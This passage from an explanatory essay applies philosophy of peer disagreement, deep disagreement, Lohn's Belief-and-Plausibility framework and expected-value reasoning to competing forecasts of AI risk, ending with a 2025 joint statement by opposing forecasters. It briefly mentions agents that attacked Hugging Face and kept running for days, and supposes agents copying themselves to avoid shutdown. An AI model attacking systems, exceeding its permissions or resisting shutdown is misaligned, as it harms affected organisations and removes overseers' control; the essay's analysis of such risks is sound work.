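On the equal-weight view, each person should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so both move to about 50%. Kelly rejects this view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* but describes cases that make it attractive. Two people with equally good eyesight stand at the finish line of a very close race, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. Most philosophers would say neither should be confident once they learn that they disagree. The same goes for two people whose equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, since neither should trust a thermometer more just because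 it is their own.

The two people split the difference between their levels of confidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The friends in Christensen's restaurant example, who calculated shares of $43 and $45, have no reason to believe the share is $44. Likewise, if Clara and Felix move to 50%, they are undecided between two very different futures and have not agreed that AI is moderately dangerous.

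Defenders of the equal-weight view also argue that rejecting it has an absurd consequence. Suppose Clara could reasonably stay 70% confident of her own answer every time she disagreed with Felix. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and could conclude, without checking a single answer, that she was the better judge.

The view has trouble when both people have misread the evidence. In Kelly's example, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person puts it at 70% and the other at 90%, so they split the difference and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it hard to believe that comparing two mistakes makes 80% reasonable, and thinks people should weigh the original evidence along with each other's opinions. Defenders answer that misleading evidence is still evidence. For example, a logician who has made a subtle error in a proof can reasonably trust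 the proof after a good colleague has checked it and found no mistake.

Many able philosophers reject the equal-weight view, so by its own standard, its supporters should be less sure of it. Christensen replies that the same could happen to much more modest principles. One example is the principle that you should give up an answer you reached after ten minutes' thought if a thousand better-informed people have independently thought hard about the question and all disagree with you. This is plainly good advice, but if enough experts came to reject it, following it would mean giving it up.

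On the steadfast view, Clara and Felix may each keep their opinion. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that a person can have an insight she can't pass on. Clara may have read so many records of agents misbehaving that she notices patterns she can't describe. But Felix may have such an insight too. In a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman, two people with equally good eyesight look at the same lawn, and one clearly sees the dean there while the other clearly sees nobody. Neither can share the experience with the other, but both should become much less sure.

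Kelly once offered another defence: an opinion is only a person's reading of the evidence, so if Clara counts Felix's reading as well, she counts the same evidence twice. The usual reply is that a skilled reading adds information, since a jury learns more from a forensic expert's opinion than from the fingerprints alone.

Kelly also imagines two people with the same evidence, one of whom gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the other slightly less. Each considers the other's figure perfectly reasonable. Kelly sees no reason for either to change their figure, unless any body of evidence permits exactly one degree of confidence. This defends small differences well, but 71% and 29% are far apart, and Clara and Felix do not regard their figures as interchangeable.

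The equal-weight view is the better guide for most people who have to decide about AI. The arguments for keeping one's view apply to people who already have an opinion or insight, and a legislator who is new to the question has neither. If she has no separate reason to trust Clara more than Felix, she should give their conclusions equal weight and then look into the one test they disagree about.

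### When argument runs out

A more pessimistic possibility is that the two sides lack what they need to argue at all. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) starts with two people running errands. One wants to buy the fish last, and the other says they should go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue because they agree about so much else, including the local roads and how bad stale fish is. They would also agree on how to settle most factual questions, for example by looking up a baseball player's record.

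Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the basic principles that people normally leave in the background. In one of his examples, abortion, two people can agree on when a foetus has a heartbeat and on the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about whether the foetus is a person, because each answer belongs to a whole way of thinking and living. He argues that they go on using the language of argument after the conditions for argument have gone, and that no rational procedure will settle their disagreement, so only persuasion is left. He adds that deep disagreements may not be common, and that a heated or stubborn disagreement need not be deep.

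In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman replies that Fogelin overlooked one way to end a disagreement, which is for both sides to suspend judgement. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each finds an equally good encyclopedia that supports his answer. Both should suspend judgement until they learn more. They then no longer disagree, although the question is still open. Feldman thinks the same holds for basic principles, since a person's evidence must support a principle, count against it, or do neither, and if it does neither, the person should suspend judgement.

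Whether this answers Fogelin depends on what he meant. According to Henderson's *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (2020), epistemologists tend to read him as saying that basic principles by their nature rule out rational argument, the claim Feldman attacks. Scholars who study argumentation tend to read him as saying that argument fails when people have too little common ground. On the second reading, anyone can check whether the AI dispute is deep by seeing how much the two sides agree on.

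The disagreement shows some signs of being deep. AI Futures calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology discusses why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the two groups also disagreed about how much a long theoretical argument can prove, and therefore about what counts as evidence. But the disagreement is not fully deep, because both sides accept the published facts about the Hugging Face incident, and both would change their forecasts if agents learned to copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

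### How much nobody knows

If Clara and Felix suspend judgement, their 50% may reflect plenty of evidence on both sides or hardly any on either.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides this difference. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He asks us to imagine a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll now have different answers:

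- **How sure can we be of a star?** Only one side in six certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim.
- **How far is a star still possible?** Two sides are certainly blank, which leaves 4/6. He calls this Plausibility, or what remains after taking away the evidence against the claim.
- **How probable is a star?** One in three of the sides we have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

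The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which here comes from the three unseen sides. Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

He applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group, whose median forecast was 25%. That 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with no ignorance, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which would mean that the group had almost no evidence either way. The sceptics' 0.1% could even reflect the same Belief in catastrophe as the concerned group's 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn says this is mathematically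 possible, but that the groups' actual arguments suggest they differed in Belief too.

The distinction also matters when someone combines opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the remainders are certainty that there will be no catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule keeps only the combinations in which the experts agree. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the answer is 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Multiplying the two experts' odds, as Clara multiplied her ratios, gives the same result.

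Lohn would use something more like an average, rather than either calculation, for two experts who have read the same articles. If Clara meets a friend who has reached 2.4 to 1 from the same reports, their combined estimate should stay at 71%. If the friend had reached those odds from entirely separate evidence, their combined odds would be 2.4 × 2.4, or 5.76 to 1, which is about 85%.

Lohn names several weaknesses in the proposal. Different rules for combining opinions give different answers, some of them paradoxical, and experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief. Another problem is that converting the three numbers to a probability assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead would make the probability of a star 1/6 + 1/4, or about 42%. For 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, an even split gives almost 50% instead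 of 25%, so when ignorance is large, the probability depends mostly on the assumption about the unseen sides.

Lohn's practical advice still holds despite these problems. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A legislator who hears "weak" both times learns that new evidence could change her view a lot, which she could not have learned from a 50% estimate alone.

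### Deciding what to do

People who can't tell whether it will rain can still decide whether to carry an umbrella by considering how heavy it is, how well it keeps the rain off, and how much they mind getting wet.

Suppose a precaution against dangerous AI costs 1 unit, and that if the danger claim is true, the average loss is 20 units. If the precaution cuts that loss by 30%, it saves 6 units when the danger is real and nothing when it isn't. It is worth taking if

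probability of danger × 20 × 0.3 > 1

which means a probability above about 17%. Clara is at 71% and Felix at 29%, so both should take it.

| The precaution cuts the loss by | Probability of danger needed | Clara (71%) | Felix (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 17% | takes it | takes it |
| 12% | about 42% | takes it | refuses |
| 5% | 100% | refuses | refuses |

A precaution that cuts the loss by 5% saves at most 1 unit, so even someone certain of the danger would only break even. With these costs, Clara and Felix disagree only about precautions that cut the loss by between 7% and 17.5%. Outside that range, they can vote the same way without settling who is right about AI. They need to know how well the precaution works, which they can often find out.

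For a precaution in the disputed range, it may be worth looking for more evidence first. For example, a legislator at 50% expects the precaution that cuts the loss by 12% to save 1.2 units at a cost of 1, a gain of 0.2. Suppose a study would move her to either 71% or 29%, with equal chances. At 71% she would take the precaution and expect to gain about 0.7, and at 29% she would refuse it and neither gain nor lose. Her average gain with the study would be about 0.35, compared with 0.2 without it, so the study is worth up to about 0.15 units to her if she can wait for it.

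Real precautions also have side effects, good and bad, which belong in the sum. Monitoring that catches a dangerous agent will also catch some ordinary accidents and thefts, so it may be worthwhile even if the tool claim is true. Other precautions do harm, as when people die because a useful medical system was delayed.

### When the stakes are enormous

The obvious objection is that a big enough loss would justify any precaution. If the loss is 20 million units instead of 20, the precaution that cuts it by 30% is worth taking whenever the probability of danger is above one in six million. A person who was 99.99% sure that software is a tool would still have to take it. Anyone could then win any argument about policy by describing a worse disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising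 an enormous reward.

Part of the reply is that someone can also claim that the precaution itself has a one in six million chance of causing an equally great loss, perhaps by delaying a discovery that would have saved humanity. If nobody has evidence for either claim, the two roughly cancel, leaving the precaution's ordinary advantages and disadvantages. Enormous stakes should count only to the extent that evidence links the precaution to the disaster.

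A precaution can also be justified in a tie without enormous stakes. Felix, who thinks the danger claim is probably false, should take the precaution that cuts the loss by 30% as long as the loss is at least 12 times the cost. For Clara, 5 times is enough. It therefore helps to lower the stakes to a figure that both sides accept and check whether the precaution is still worth its cost. If it is worth its cost only when the loss runs into the millions, the argument for it depends on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

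This check has a drawback, because human extinction would be an enormous loss, and a rule that ignores very large stakes will sometimes reject a precaution that people should have taken. No agreed line separates a small probability that deserves attention from a tiny one that doesn't. But the difficulty arises at one in six million, and Clara's and Felix's estimates are both far from that.

### What opponents have put in writing

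The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 shows how much real opponents can agree on. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the *AI 2027* forecasters together with Narayanan and Kapoor and wrote the first draft, which they all revised until they were satisfied that it expressed their views.

Besides the points about strong AGI, they agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might match or beat the best people on nearly all the standard tests of the time, perhaps even the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

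These predictions can't help Clara and Felix choose between the two claims, because both sides said the same things might happen. If one of those things does happen, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 to 1. One shared expectation already looks doubtful. The statement says that before strong AGI, AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days.

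The two sides also agreed on policy:

- AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical things such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers of the most advanced systems should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers need better legal protection.
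- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Using AI more widely in the economy is generally good, partly because people learn from it and can build defences with it.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Most of these are the kind of precaution that both Clara and Felix would take. An audit is a small burden compared with a disaster, and it can catch a careless company as well as a disobedient agent. The signatories had different reasons for supporting some of the items. The *AI 2027* forecasters think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of what people do. The list doesn't include a pause in development, which would be a much greater burden. The signatories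 also spoke only for themselves, so others on each side may be less willing to sign.

They disagreed about what would happen if AI began to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would set off the rapid loop that *AI 2027* predicts, because other obstacles, such as a shortage of real-world data, would slow progress. But they have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself in this way. They have therefore named in advance a result with a ratio well away from 1 to 1.

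The statement ends by promising more such signs, from joint work then under way on measurements that would show early on which of the two futures was coming. Nearly a year later, that work does not appear to have led to any published measurements.
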